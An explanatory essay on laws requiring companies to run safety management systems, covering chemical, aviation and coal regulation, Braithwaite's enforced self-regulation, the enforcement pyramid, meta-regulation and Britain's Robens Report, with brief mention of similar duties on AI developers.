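# Laws that require companies to run their own safety management systems: enforced self-regulation from factories, railways and aircraft to AI developers

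## What it means to require a safety management system by law

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's documented routine for finding hazards, judging and reducing risks, checking that the measures work, and assigning responsibility. Many companies run one by choice, but in some industries the law requires it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed such a duty on chemical plants in 1992, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the same for airlines in 2015. Canada requires its railways to have an SMS, and California, New York and the European Union have recently placed comparable duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

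These laws require a company to have a method for managing danger but leave the company to decide what precautions to take. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the approach its name and noted its resemblance to "enforced self-regulation", the criminologist John Braithwaite's 1982 term for a system in which a company writes its own safety rules, the state approves or checks them, and breaking them is punishable by law. The two approaches overlap a lot, but not completely. For example, a Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how they could reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but does not require them to follow the plan.

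People have argued for decades about whether such laws change how anyone works or only produce documents. The example of a leaking ammonia tank can illustrate most of the concepts needed to follow that argument.

### One leak and three kinds of rule

Farm suppliers store anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser, as a liquid under pressure. When it escapes, it becomes a suffocating gas. NIOSH's *Ammonia*, a data sheet from the US research institute for workplace safety, lists air with 300 parts per million of it as immediately dangerous to life. OSHA's *Preventing the Uncontrolled Release of Anhydrous Ammonia at Loading Stations* (2005) describes a leak at a grain facility in North Dakota. An employee drove off with a nurse tank (a small wheeled tank that carries ammonia to the field) while the transfer hoses were still attached. The fixed pipes had no valves to cut off an abnormal flow. About four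 tons escaped, and a customer died in hospital.

A regulator can respond by prescribing specific precautions. OSHA's ammonia storage rule, *29 CFR § 1910.111* (2014), for example, requires permanent tanks to stand at least 50 feet from a dug well, forbids brass and copper pipe, and requires hoses under tank pressure to have a burst pressure of at least 1,750 pounds per square inch. After the accident, North Dakota added more precautions to its own regulation, including anchored pipework or breakaway couplings where nurse tanks are filled, and shutoff valves that a worker can trip from a distance. Inspectors can easily check such requirements against a list. But someone in government has to think of each failure before writing a rule to prevent it, and often that happens only after the failure has killed someone.

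A law that prescribes a result leaves the means to the company. OSHA limits ammonia in workplace air to 50 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour day, and the employer may meet the limit with fans, better seals or a different layout. The storage rule similarly requires loading systems to have "suitable devices to prevent the emptying of the storage containers" if a hose severs. OSHA classes that as a performance standard because the employer decides where the devices go, although the next sentence of the rule names two types of valve, so it is not purely a performance standard. An air limit is workable because anyone with a meter can measure the air. Prescribing a result works less well for a four-ton release, because a careless depot can go for years without one and an inspector learns little from its clean record.

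The remaining option is to prescribe how the company manages the risk. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the 1992 rule for chemical plants, covers systems that hold more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. It requires the employer to assemble a team, including at least one person who has worked on the process, to work out what could go wrong. The team must use a recognised method, such as a fault tree or a structured round of what-if questions. The employer must resolve the team's findings on a written schedule, write operating procedures, and review changes to equipment or chemicals before making them. If a catastrophic release happens or nearly happens, the employer must start an investigation within 48 hours. The rule sets no distances from wells. A team that did this work honestly at a loading station would ask what happens when a driver forgets the hose, and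 would probably arrive at the couplings and valves that North Dakota ended up prescribing. However, the rule didn't apply to the station where the customer died, because it held too little ammonia.

Coglianese and Lazer sort the three kinds of rule by the stage at which the law intervenes. Management rules apply while the company is still planning, precaution rules apply when it acts, and result rules apply to the outcome. They think management rules make most sense where sites differ too much for one precaution to fit them all and where the government cannot easily measure the result. Chemical plants meet both conditions fairly well.

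*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) treats it as a mistake to call management rules "performance-based", as people sometimes do. The label hides the fact that a company can, in principle, carry out every step of a management rule and still have an explosion, because the rule does not require the absence of explosions.

Real legal regimes mix all of these. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that mandates for management systems tend to accompany rules aimed at specific risks. A large ammonia depot must keep set distances from wells, stay within a limit for ammonia in the air and analyse its hazards. It also has a goal-setting duty, meaning a duty to reach a standard of safety by whatever means the company chooses. In US law this is the duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards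 that are likely to kill or seriously injure. The process safety rule also requires some specific precautions indirectly. Employers must document that their equipment meets "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and industry codes full of valve specifications can count as such.

### The parts of a system, and one report passing through them

The FAA's 2015 airline rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, describes a safety management system (SMS) as a safety policy, formal methods for finding and controlling hazards, continual assessment, and the promotion of a safety culture. The current regulation, *Safety Management Systems* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, groups the duties under a heading for each of these (safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion) and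 a fifth for recordkeeping.

Suppose a large ammonia depot has a safety management system with these headings. A loader sees a driver start to pull away with the hose still attached and shouts. The driver stops before anything leaks.

Whether anyone else hears of it depends first on *policy*. Management has made one person accountable for safety, with the power to spend money on it, and has promised in writing not to punish people who report honest mistakes, so the loader files a report. *Risk management* comes next. The safety manager and two loaders review how the station works, judge how likely a pull-away is and how bad it would be, and choose what to do. OSHA recommends measures such as wheel chocks that the crew removes last, a walk around the vehicle before it leaves, and breakaway devices. The depot brings in chocks at once and orders a breakaway coupling for the spring.

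*Assurance* means checking whether the new routine works. Over the next months, somebody watches loadings, counts near misses and finds that drivers skip the chocks on busy mornings. The depot sends the problem back to risk management and brings the coupling forward. *Promotion* covers training in the new routine and telling the loader what came of the report. Telling the loader takes almost no effort and is easy to leave out, but it probably has a large effect on whether the loader files another report.

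An outsider can audit all this in two ways. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks that the process exists and that people follow it, for example that the chock rule is in the manual, the drivers have been trained and the chocks are under the wheels. In an effectiveness audit, the auditor checks whether the process reduces risk, which here means whether a truck can still tear off a hose and how much ammonia would escape if it did. A depot whose crew follows a useless procedure will pass only the compliance audit. The process safety rule combines the two under the heading "Compliance Audits", where it requires employers to certify every three years that their procedures "are adequate and are being followed". The aviation regulation separates them more, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety performance monitoring and measurement* lists auditing processes and evaluating the SMS as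 separate duties.

### Safety culture, and what a law can order

A safety management system doesn't work unless workers, such as loaders, are willing to report problems. Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organisation treat risk, including whether they report problems and whether anyone listens. Regulators mostly describe it using terms the psychologist James Reason set out in 1997. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which reviewed Boeing, also uses his five components.

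In a *reporting* culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own. They will do so only if the culture is also *just*, meaning that nobody is punished for an unintentional mistake. A *learning* culture draws lessons from the reports and acts on them, and a *flexible* one changes procedures that contribute to errors. In an *informed* culture, the people who run the operation know its actual condition. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) treats "informed" as the whole and the other four as its parts, while the Boeing panel lists all five side by side, but the difference matters little.

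A law can require the depot to have a reporting form and hold a meeting about every report, and it can forbid the depot to sack the person who filed it. Requiring the loader to trust the depot's managers is harder, because a legal duty needs something that an inspector can observe and a court can find missing. The National Academies borrow a distinction from the organisational scholar Edgar Schein, who separated an organisation's visible artifacts and stated values from its shared assumptions, which people take so much for granted that they cannot readily put them into words. Artifacts, such as documents and procedures, are the easiest to change, and assumptions are the hardest.

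In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general faulted the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture. The FAA's safety office considered using surveys, workshops and interviews, but decided that this thorough method would take too many resources and too much specialist skill for routine oversight. Its researchers instead added prompts to the existing inspection forms so that inspectors could note worrying behaviour. The National Academies doubted that the office had the expertise to assess culture and thought evaluating a company's SMS would be easier. Penalties based on staff survey answers would also give managers an incentive to coach those answers. The enforceable content of the 2015 rule's requirement to promote a safety culture is therefore training and communication.

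### The bridge claim and its rival

Supporters of these laws therefore count on what a law can order to bring about, indirectly, what it cannot. The *bridge claim* is that required routines will make people report, discuss and correct hazards, and that with enough repetition they will do so out of habit, whether or not an inspector is due. In the classic statement of this claim, Reason wrote that a safety culture grows little by little, out of the "persistent and successful application" of practical measures. The FAA goes further in a passage that the Boeing panel reproduces, saying that an SMS "includes requirements that will enhance the safety attitudes of an organization".

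Reason's sentence supports much less than the FAA's does. He described measures that *succeed* and did not say that a government could produce such measures by law. A case for mandates based on his observation has to assume that a company under orders will set up routines that work, that staff will use them, that reports will lead to repairs, and that nobody will suffer for speaking up. If nobody acts on the loader's report, the loader also gets into the habit of not reporting.

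The claim is also somewhat circular. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, warns in its safety manual that an organisation that meets every requirement for a safety management system but lacks a positive safety culture is likely to underperform. If that is right, a mandate may achieve least at the companies that prompted the government to legislate.

The *rival claim* is that the routines produce only paper compliance, meaning the company has the documents and procedures that the law requires but daily work doesn't change. At the depot, the same near miss then leads to a numbered form, an entry reading "driver reminded", a new page in the manual and a sheet of signatures, but a truck can still leave the next week with the hose attached.

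Coglianese and Lazer give reasons to expect this. An honest plan may commit a firm to expensive measures, which gives it an incentive to treat planning as a "paper exercise" or to leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to spot. The knowledge that makes a company the right party to look for hazards also makes it best able to hide them. Inspectors do not always see much, either. In the early years of a US food-safety rule of the same type, they visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line they had picked was not running, so they reviewed paperwork.

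A company can comply only on paper without acting in bad faith, though, because everyone involved may believe that the system is working. The National Academies describe a "bureaucratic" stage of safety culture in which a safety officer collects statistics and standardises procedures, hardly anyone checks whether people use or understand them, and workers who report incidents hear little back.

A mandate could also prevent accidents without changing anybody's habits, a possibility that neither claim covers. A team that does its hazard analysis grudgingly, and only once, may still notice that a valve is missing, and once installed, the valve will close whatever the staff believe about safety. Coglianese and Lazer make a related point about incentives: companies may never look for some improvements because the search costs more than they expect to gain, but if a law forces them to look, they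 may find changes worth making for their own sake. If a mandate did reduce accidents in these ways, that would refute the claim that it produces only paperwork, but it would not establish the bridge claim.

### Evidence that could separate them

Manuals, training records and a clean compliance audit don't show whether a safety management system is changing people's habits, since a company would have them either way. Safety reports from staff are better evidence. If habits are forming, the number of reports should go up after the system starts, even while the site is getting safer, and people should be reporting their own mistakes. The count alone is weak evidence, because a manager can set a quota. It helps to look also at what the company did about each report, how long it took, and whether it changed the equipment or only reminded someone to be careful.

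The National Academies list some indicators of this sort for aviation, including tests of whether employees understand the risk controls and can carry them out, feedback between front-line staff and the people who develop the systems, the company's response to unexpected hazards, and whether it corrects audit deficiencies on time. The best evidence probably comes from cases where safety costs money, such as when a supervisor stops a profitable job on a junior worker's word, with no inspector present, and managers back the decision.

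The best evidence on whether a mandate reduces accidents would come from comparing companies before and after it took effect with similar companies that it did not cover. Without that comparison, a fall in accidents caused by better equipment or a year of low production can be wrongly attributed to the mandate. The method works for injuries and small leaks, which happen often enough to measure a change, but it works badly for the disasters that most of these laws exist to prevent, because few companies ever have one. A site's record on small leaks may also be a poor guide to its risk of a large one.

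## Braithwaite's 1982 proposal and the theory that followed

Braithwaite studied corporate crime, which he defined as any company conduct that the law punishes, before he turned to safety rules. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. He concluded that no government would ever pay for enough inspectors, and that companies' own inspectors were often better. At one Australian drug plant, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also set traps that state inspectors had no legal power to set. One quality manager, who suspected that his laboratory staff dismissed low readings as errors, slipped weak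 samples into their work to see whether the staff would report them.

However, a company that can find violations may not want to fix them. If it polices itself voluntarily, it will stop violations that cost it money, but it will usually ignore its inspectors when their advice is expensive. Braithwaite's proposal keeps the company's inspectors but prevents management from quietly overruling them.

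### One rule from draft to prosecution

Suppose the ammonia depot belongs to a company that runs forty of them. After the near miss with the hose, the company drafts a rule that the loader must take the driver's key before connecting the hose and return it only when the hose is back on its rack.

Braithwaite's model requires the company to write such rules, and he suggested punishing a failure to write them more severely than a failure to follow them. The company sends its draft to a state agency, which compares it with minimum standards set by the legislature. These standards could be quite demanding. For coal mines, he imagined a statute requiring the agency to approve only rules that would halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Outsiders can also comment on the draft. For example, the loaders' union might point out that many drivers carry a spare key. The agency would then send the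 draft back, the company would add a lock on the truck's wheel, and the agency would approve the rule. An approved rule has the force of law, but only for the company that wrote it. A competitor can write a different rule or copy this one from a public register.

The company must also set up a compliance group independent of the people who run the depots. The group visits one depot and finds that loaders leave the keys in the trucks on busy mornings. It tells management to stop this and to discipline the depot manager. If management does both, the matter ends there and the group's report stays confidential. Braithwaite accepted this secrecy because he thought the group would write less frankly if officials routinely read its reports.

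Now suppose a vice-president refuses because it is planting season and the trucks are queuing. The director of compliance must report the refusal to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The agency can then prosecute the company for breaking its own key rule, using the group's report as evidence, even if no ammonia has escaped. Braithwaite found a precedent in a case against the carmaker Chrysler, which had departed from specifications the government had approved. Chrysler argued that its cars still met federal emission limits, but the court upheld the penalties.

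State inspectors would spend most of their time auditing the compliance group. They would check whether it was independent and how often the company disciplined the people the group caught. They would still make some surprise visits to depots and inspect small firms directly, since a firm with five employees can't support an independent compliance group.

### His arguments, and the weaknesses he conceded

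A rule written for one company can be short and specific, which makes it easier to enforce. Braithwaite's main example was accounting. Many countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, but a company accused of breaking that duty could always find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. If the company had written its own accounting rules and the state had approved them, there would be much less to argue about.

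The agency could also approve a change for one company without worrying about setting a precedent for all the others. In Australian slaughterhouses, health officials wanted the floors washed often, while safety officials wanted them dry because the workers carried knives. The two agencies were deadlocked over a general rule, but each slaughterhouse could have proposed its own solution.

Braithwaite expected managers to respect rules they had written themselves, since they could no longer excuse a violation by calling the law stupid. This argument comes closest to the bridge claim. He cited research showing that people accept decisions more readily when they take part in them. That research supports his argument less than it seems to, because most of the loaders at forty depots would have had no part in writing the key rule.

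Braithwaite put more weight on deterring companies from overruling the compliance group. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone, but illegally discharging it into the James River in Virginia eventually cost the company almost $30 million. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have fixed the problem if a compliance group had threatened to go to the authorities.

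He also spent about a quarter of the article on objections. One was that approving thousands of separate rulebooks could overwhelm an agency. US mine safety officials, who already approved some company plans, told him that most plans took a couple of person-days to approve and a novel one up to thirty. For dust control, about 90 percent of the submissions were agency questionnaires that companies had filled in. Braithwaite found this reassuring. But a company that fills in the agency's form is hardly writing its own rules, so approvals may have been quick partly because the plans involved little tailoring.

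Another danger was capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A national campaign group may fight a weak national standard but never hear of a weak permit for one factory. Braithwaite answered that local people sometimes pay closer attention, and that protests by miners had forced the mine safety agency to withdraw its approval of some roof-support plans. He wanted national limits that no company could negotiate, as with coal dust, where a lenient local deal would be too dangerous.

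Companies might also write their rules to evade the purpose of the law, and their lawyers would certainly study the drafts more closely than any official would. Braithwaite conceded there was "no satisfactory answer" to this problem. He suspected that complicated general laws gave lawyers even more to exploit, but said that only evidence could settle the question.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group, which depends on the company for its pay and promotions. He proposed that compliance staff answer to a head of compliance rather than the managers they inspect, and that this head set their bonuses. At some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director, and only in writing. Few presidents would risk personal blame for an injury to save one batch of a drug. Management could still make life miserable for the group through budgets,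 travel approvals and bad offices, and Braithwaite admitted that no arrangement would remove every such threat.

His evidence that these groups often win internal battles comes mostly from drug companies, which had their own reasons to want tough inspectors, since a bad batch brings lawsuits and lost customers. The argument about the president assumes little is at stake commercially. A president has much more reason to overrule the group if the group wants to stop the company's main product.

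In an appendix, Braithwaite wrote that a company's culture determines the safety of its products more than anything else, and that written rules might not be the best way to shape that culture. He sketched an alternative in which executives would write down hard ethical decisions and circulate them as precedents, but he did not recommend it.

### Partial versions in 1982

No existing regime combined state-enforced rules written by companies with a compliance group that the state required and monitored, but Braithwaite found these elements separately.

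In aviation, an airline planning a new route proposed its own flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment. The national authority approved them and could punish the airline for not following them. This did not always work. Braithwaite partly blamed the crash of an Air New Zealand aircraft in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, on officials who had not examined an unusual route carefully enough.

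American coal mines came closest to Braithwaite's proposal in how rules were written and approved. Operators submitted plans for ventilation, dust control and roof support, and could devise their own methods if these protected miners equally well. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for failing to follow an approved roof plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive had been imprisoned for breaking privately written rules.

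The best example of internal enforcement was drug testing. Some companies had allegedly replaced laboratory animals that fell ill during trials. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules requiring each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit, which had to report problems to management. But the FDA wrote these rules itself, and after industry objections it decided not to ask routinely for the units' findings.

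Mines also had examiners, themselves miners, who checked for hazards before each shift and recorded violations in a book that state inspectors read. Braithwaite cited their frank entries as evidence that insiders will report on their employer. He also noted that no examiner seemed to have been prosecuted for failing to report. His model relies on the threat of such prosecutions, so its main safeguard was untested even in the industry that most resembled the model.

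### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to settle an old argument about what an agency should do when a company breaks the rules. Officials trusted persuasion, while academics trusted punishment. The book drew on game theory from Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and on Braithwaite's years of fieldwork with inspectors and managers.

They start by observing that managers have mixed motives. Some obey the law only when it pays, many obey it most of the time because it is the law, and the same person can do both in different situations. Managers who obey only when it pays will take advantage of an agency that only persuades. But an agency that mostly punishes insults managers who think of themselves as responsible, and leads the industry to organise against it. It also wastes money, because its inspectors spend their time in court.

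Under the proposed solution, the agency starts gently and escalates only if it has to. At the depot, an inspector who finds keys in the trucks first explains the problem and asks the manager to fix it. If nothing changes, the agency sends a warning letter. It can then impose a fine, bring a criminal prosecution, suspend the depot's licence and finally revoke it permanently. When the depot starts to comply, the agency goes back to cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. The strategy is a version of tit-for-tat, which does well in repeated games where both players gain from cooperating but each can gain more in a single round by cheating.

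Persuasion at the base depends on what the manager expects to happen next. Suppose the wheel locks cost $50,000 and the worst the agency can do is write another letter. A manager who cares only about money will negotiate for as long as possible, because delay costs nothing. If each refusal brings a more expensive response, agreeing early is cheaper, and the inspector may never need to mention a penalty.

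The severe penalty also has to be one the agency could plausibly use. Nobody believes an agency will close a depot over one forgotten key, so if closure is its only power, the manager can safely ignore the threat. The regulation scholar Colin Scott, in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid". He thinks it may be worse than having no formal powers, since an agency without them can sometimes still use bad publicity.

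The fieldwork found that safety directors at coal mines and directors of nursing at care homes sometimes took an inspector aside, pointed out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to correct, and asked the inspector to insist that the company act. This matters for safety management systems because staff who had already found a problem still needed a threat from outside to get it fixed. They were more willing to talk to a friendly inspector than a hostile one.

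The evidence for the whole pyramid is weaker. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that almost never used their enormous powers. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". But the data could not show whether they achieved more than others, since an agency could impose very few penalties either because companies fear it or because they have captured it. Lawyers have also objected that the pyramid treats companies differently for the same violation. Scott thinks agencies can largely answer this by publishing their enforcement policies and reporting what they do under them.

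The book has a second pyramid for choosing how to regulate a whole industry. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base and enforced self-regulation is the next step up, followed by ordinary government rules with increasingly automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite also revised the 1982 model. To counter capture, they wanted public interest groups to comment on company rules and, where feasible, to sit on the internal inspection group. They also suggested default rules for companies, especially small ones, that would rather not write their own.

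### Parker's meta-regulation

Meta-regulation means the regulation of self-regulation. *What is meta-regulation?* says the term is probably best known for arrangements in which a business develops its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval, which is close to Braithwaite's model. The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker uses it more broadly. In *Meta-regulation*, Parker (2002) argues that the law should force companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report the results, so that agencies can judge whether workplaces are becoming safer. She is in effect asking for effectiveness audits as well as compliance audits. At the depot, the company would have to find out whether the key rule had reduced the number of trucks pulling away with the hose attached, and tell the agency.

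Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes how a company gets to this point. It first commits itself to responding to a problem, then acquires the skills to do so, and finally builds that purpose into its ordinary decisions. It can stall at any stage, so regulators and other outsiders have to keep pushing. Much depends on insiders such as environmental managers and in-house lawyers, and outside pressure can strengthen their position against their colleagues.

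Critics think this gives companies too much credit. Parker cites Tombs and Whyte, who argued in 2013 that negotiating over compliance hides a conflict between what businesses do and what the public needs. A related criticism is that a law about internal processes lets a company avoid choosing between its profits and its social duties. In a paper also titled *Meta-regulation*, Parker replies that a law with this defect does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation. Her reply defends the concept but does not show how many real laws meet the criteria. *Meta-Regulation in Practice*, drawing on a seventeen-year study of the Australian energy industry, argues that the theory rests on questionable assumptions about how moral and rational the participants are.

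### When to choose management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer set two conditions for management rules, which are that sites vary and that results are hard to measure. Both concern what the government can easily find out. Variation over time also counts, because a required precaution goes out of date if the technology changes quickly. Where both conditions hold, companies know much more than the government about what could go wrong.

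Their food case shows both conditions. American meat inspectors had traditionally relied on sight and smell, which do not detect bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had shipped. The plants also varied too much for one set of precautions. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to identify the steps at which it could control a hazard, set a limit for each step and keep records. Their industrial case is OSHA's rule on chemical accidents, which covered more than 25,000 very different sites, and their environmental case is the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals.

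Whether a law should require planning, implementation or both depends on what companies would do anyway. Coglianese and Lazer show this with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study of its processes will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the law forces firms to act on whatever they find, and there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that costs $2 million to fix. The expected value becomes

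0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm would rather not look. A law that requires only implementation can therefore discourage the search for hazards.

The government can also require the study, but the expected penalty for refusing must exceed what the firm loses by doing it. If the study costs $50,000, the firm loses $150,000 on average by doing it, so with a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million. Even then, the firm could do a superficial study unless inspectors can recognise one.

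Massachusetts expected that planning alone would be enough, because firms would find changes that saved them money. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This fits the theory, although the firms were reporting on themselves and might have made some of the changes anyway. Coglianese and Lazer think firms usually have too little reason either to plan or to follow their plans, so the law has to enforce both.

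The government must also decide how detailed the planning duty should be. Massachusetts requires companies to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find options, which is hard for an inspector to judge. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the situations that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, such as emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. That is easier to check, but too much detail would remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Private auditors can make up for a shortage of inspectors, but they have a reason to go easy on the companies that pay them.

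### The missing approval

The government can approve each plan before the company uses it, keep it on file without approving it, or look at it only during an inspection or after an accident. Braithwaite's model requires approval in advance, but many real regimes do without it. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans beforehand, for example, while the United States did not, apparently because the FDA had too little money. The regimes that Braithwaite and Coglianese and Lazer describe differ considerably:

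| US regime, as described in 1982 or 2003 | Does an official approve the company's plan first? | Must the company follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal-mine roof plans (1982) | Yes | Yes |
| Oil-spill plans (1982) | No, an engineer certifies it | Yes |
| Meat and poultry safety plans (2003) | No | Yes |
| Massachusetts toxic chemical plans (2003) | No, a state-authorised planner certifies it | No |

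Meat plants show what can happen when regulators don't approve companies' safety plans. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they were trained to check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, and in 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they could need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Braithwaite had guessed that junior officials could handle most approvals by following guidelines. The meat plans suggest this works only when the agency already understands the hazards well.

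Braithwaite's duty to report being overruled is also rare. None of his own examples included it.

When an agency can reject weak rules before approving them, punishing a company for breaking its own rules holds it to a reasonable standard. Without an approval requirement, companies that promise more take on more legal risk, so the safest rule for a company to write is a vague or undemanding one. The EPA's oil-spill regulation had this weakness in 1982, because the agency read a company's plan only after a spill. SB 53, California's 2025 law for AI developers, has the same weakness because it penalises a company for breaking a safety framework that no official had to approve.

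## The Robens Report and British workplace safety law

Britain rebuilt its workplace safety law around self-regulation in 1974, eight years before Braithwaite published his model. Parliament gave every employer a broad duty to keep people safe and left the employer to work out how, without asking officials to approve companies' safety rules. The design came from a committee that the government appointed in May 1970 under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who ran the nationalised coal industry.

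Each year, about 1,000 people died at work in Britain and about half a million were injured. Parliament had built up the safety law over more than a century, usually in response to one disaster or scandal at a time. By 1970 there were nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of rules made under them. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the enforcement with local councils. A chemical works might have to satisfy several of these bodies. Yet about five million people, including staff in schools and hospitals, worked in places that no safety statute covered.

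The Robens Report, *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens and colleagues, 1972), gives an example from Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing oil tanks in 1969. The fire brigade thought the site might legally be a factory, which would make factory inspectors responsible for it. The inspector who came was unsure whether the factory rules or the construction rules applied, and asked a superior. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, there was an explosion. The committee objected that officials had to work out which law applied before they could decide which experts to send, though it did not blame the explosion on the legal confusion.

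Progress in reducing accidents also seemed to have stalled. In the first decade of the twentieth century, 17.5 factory workers in every 100,000 died in accidents each year, and by the 1960s the rate had fallen to 4.5. But the committee found no clear trend in deaths within the 1960s, and reported accidents rose during the first half of the decade.

The committee knew these figures were unreliable. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015), a history of the report, describes government surveys that compared accident reports with claims for injury benefit. Factories had failed to report about 40 percent of the accidents they were legally required to report, and those with fewer than 100 workers had failed to report half. Some of the rise may therefore have come from better reporting. The surveys also gave reason to doubt that self-regulation would work, since reporting an accident is one of the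 easier duties a safety law can impose on a company.

### Too much law, and apathy

The committee complained mainly that there was too much law. Rules from 1902 on making felt hats and from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force. New rules took five years on average to go from first draft to publication.

The rules also dealt mostly with physical things such as machine guards and lighting. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents involved a clear breach of a regulation. The inspectors blamed most of the accidents on work habits, untidy sites and human error, so they did not think more regulations would have helped.

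The committee claimed that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy", and people still dispute this. It reasoned partly that, at the death rate of the 1960s, a factory with 500 workers would have a fatal accident about once in 44 years, so hardly anyone there would learn caution from experience. The committee thought detailed law made apathy worse by leading people to see safety as the inspectors' job. It also considered more frequent inspection impracticable because there were hundreds of thousands of workplaces to cover.

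The report proposed replacing the old statutes with a single Act that stated general principles, supported by codes of practice and administered by one national authority. Companies were to manage safety as they managed production or marketing. A named director would be responsible for it, and the company would look for hazards before anyone got hurt, audit its own precautions and consult its workers. This is recognisably a safety management system, although the committee wanted the law to require only parts of it, including a written safety policy. The committee hoped writing one would be "a salutary exercise" for employers who had never done so, which is a modest form of the bridge claim.

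The committee was less independent of the inspectors than its report suggests. Factory inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century. Sirrs found in the archives that the chief inspector told the committee in July 1970 that enforcement was bringing diminishing returns, and that the committee accepted this without much scrutiny. The Trades Union Congress, which represents Britain's unions, wanted more inspectors and higher fines, but the committee quickly dismissed the idea. It had settled its main conclusions by January 1971, about seven months after its first meeting. Its report is therefore weak evidence that the inspectors were right about their own methods.

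Robens was a controversial choice to lead an inquiry into workplace safety. He was chairman of the National Coal Board in October 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at the village school. Ashton (2022) recounts in *Reflections on Robens* that he was slow to visit and wrongly blamed "natural unknown springs" under the tip, when the springs were common knowledge. The official inquiry into the disaster strongly criticised both him and the Board. The political scientist Iain McLean later called Robens's appointment "beyond satire", though the head of the TUC had suggested him.

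The Robens Report cites Aberfan as a case of Parliament legislating only after a disaster. Aberfan is at least as good an example of a large employer that had few rules to follow about its spoil tips and did not take the initiative to deal with the danger.

### The dispute over apathy

Early critics thought the committee had mistaken the cause of accidents. Anthony Woolf, in an article subtitled *The Wrong Approach* (1973), and the sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, in *Safety or Profit* (1973), blamed the pressure to produce. Nichols and Armstrong described factory accidents in which men were hurt while trying to keep production going or restart it after a fault. On this account, the loader who skips the wheel chocks on a busy morning may care a good deal about safety but be under pressure from his manager to clear a queue of trucks.

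Patrick Kinnersly, who wrote a handbook on workplace hazards for trade unionists, attacked a different passage. The committee had written that employers and workers had a "greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most matters, and that there was no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety. Kinnersly called this a dangerous myth. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock mocked the report's message as less law and therefore more safety. According to Hansard (1973), one speaker told the Commons that anyone with a fortnight's experience in a steelworks could have explained even the report's less contested findings to the committee in ten minutes.

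Defenders reply that the committee never meant to blame the victims. Ashton points out that the committee put the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them", and told employers to examine their own attitudes first. Sirrs agrees that it held managers at least as culpable as workers.

I find that a good answer to the charge of blaming workers.

It does not deal with production pressure, because a board can take safety seriously and still know that slowing the production line would cost money. The committee partly answered this by arguing that companies underestimate the cost of accidents and would spend more on prevention if they measured it. When prevention still costs a company more than it saves, only outside pressure is left to make the company act, and the committee wanted less of that pressure than the unions did.

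The building-site survey's count of breaches can't show whether a site was untidy because people were indifferent or because they had a tight deadline.

### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

Both main parties supported the reform. A Conservative minister introduced a bill in January 1974, and a Labour government passed the Act that July with few changes. The Act extended protection to nearly all workers. It also led to a new commission, on which unions and employers sat, and to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law. The two bodies merged in 2008.

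The Act's central provision is a goal-setting duty that requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to members of the public whom their work may endanger. Workers must take reasonable care of themselves and others.

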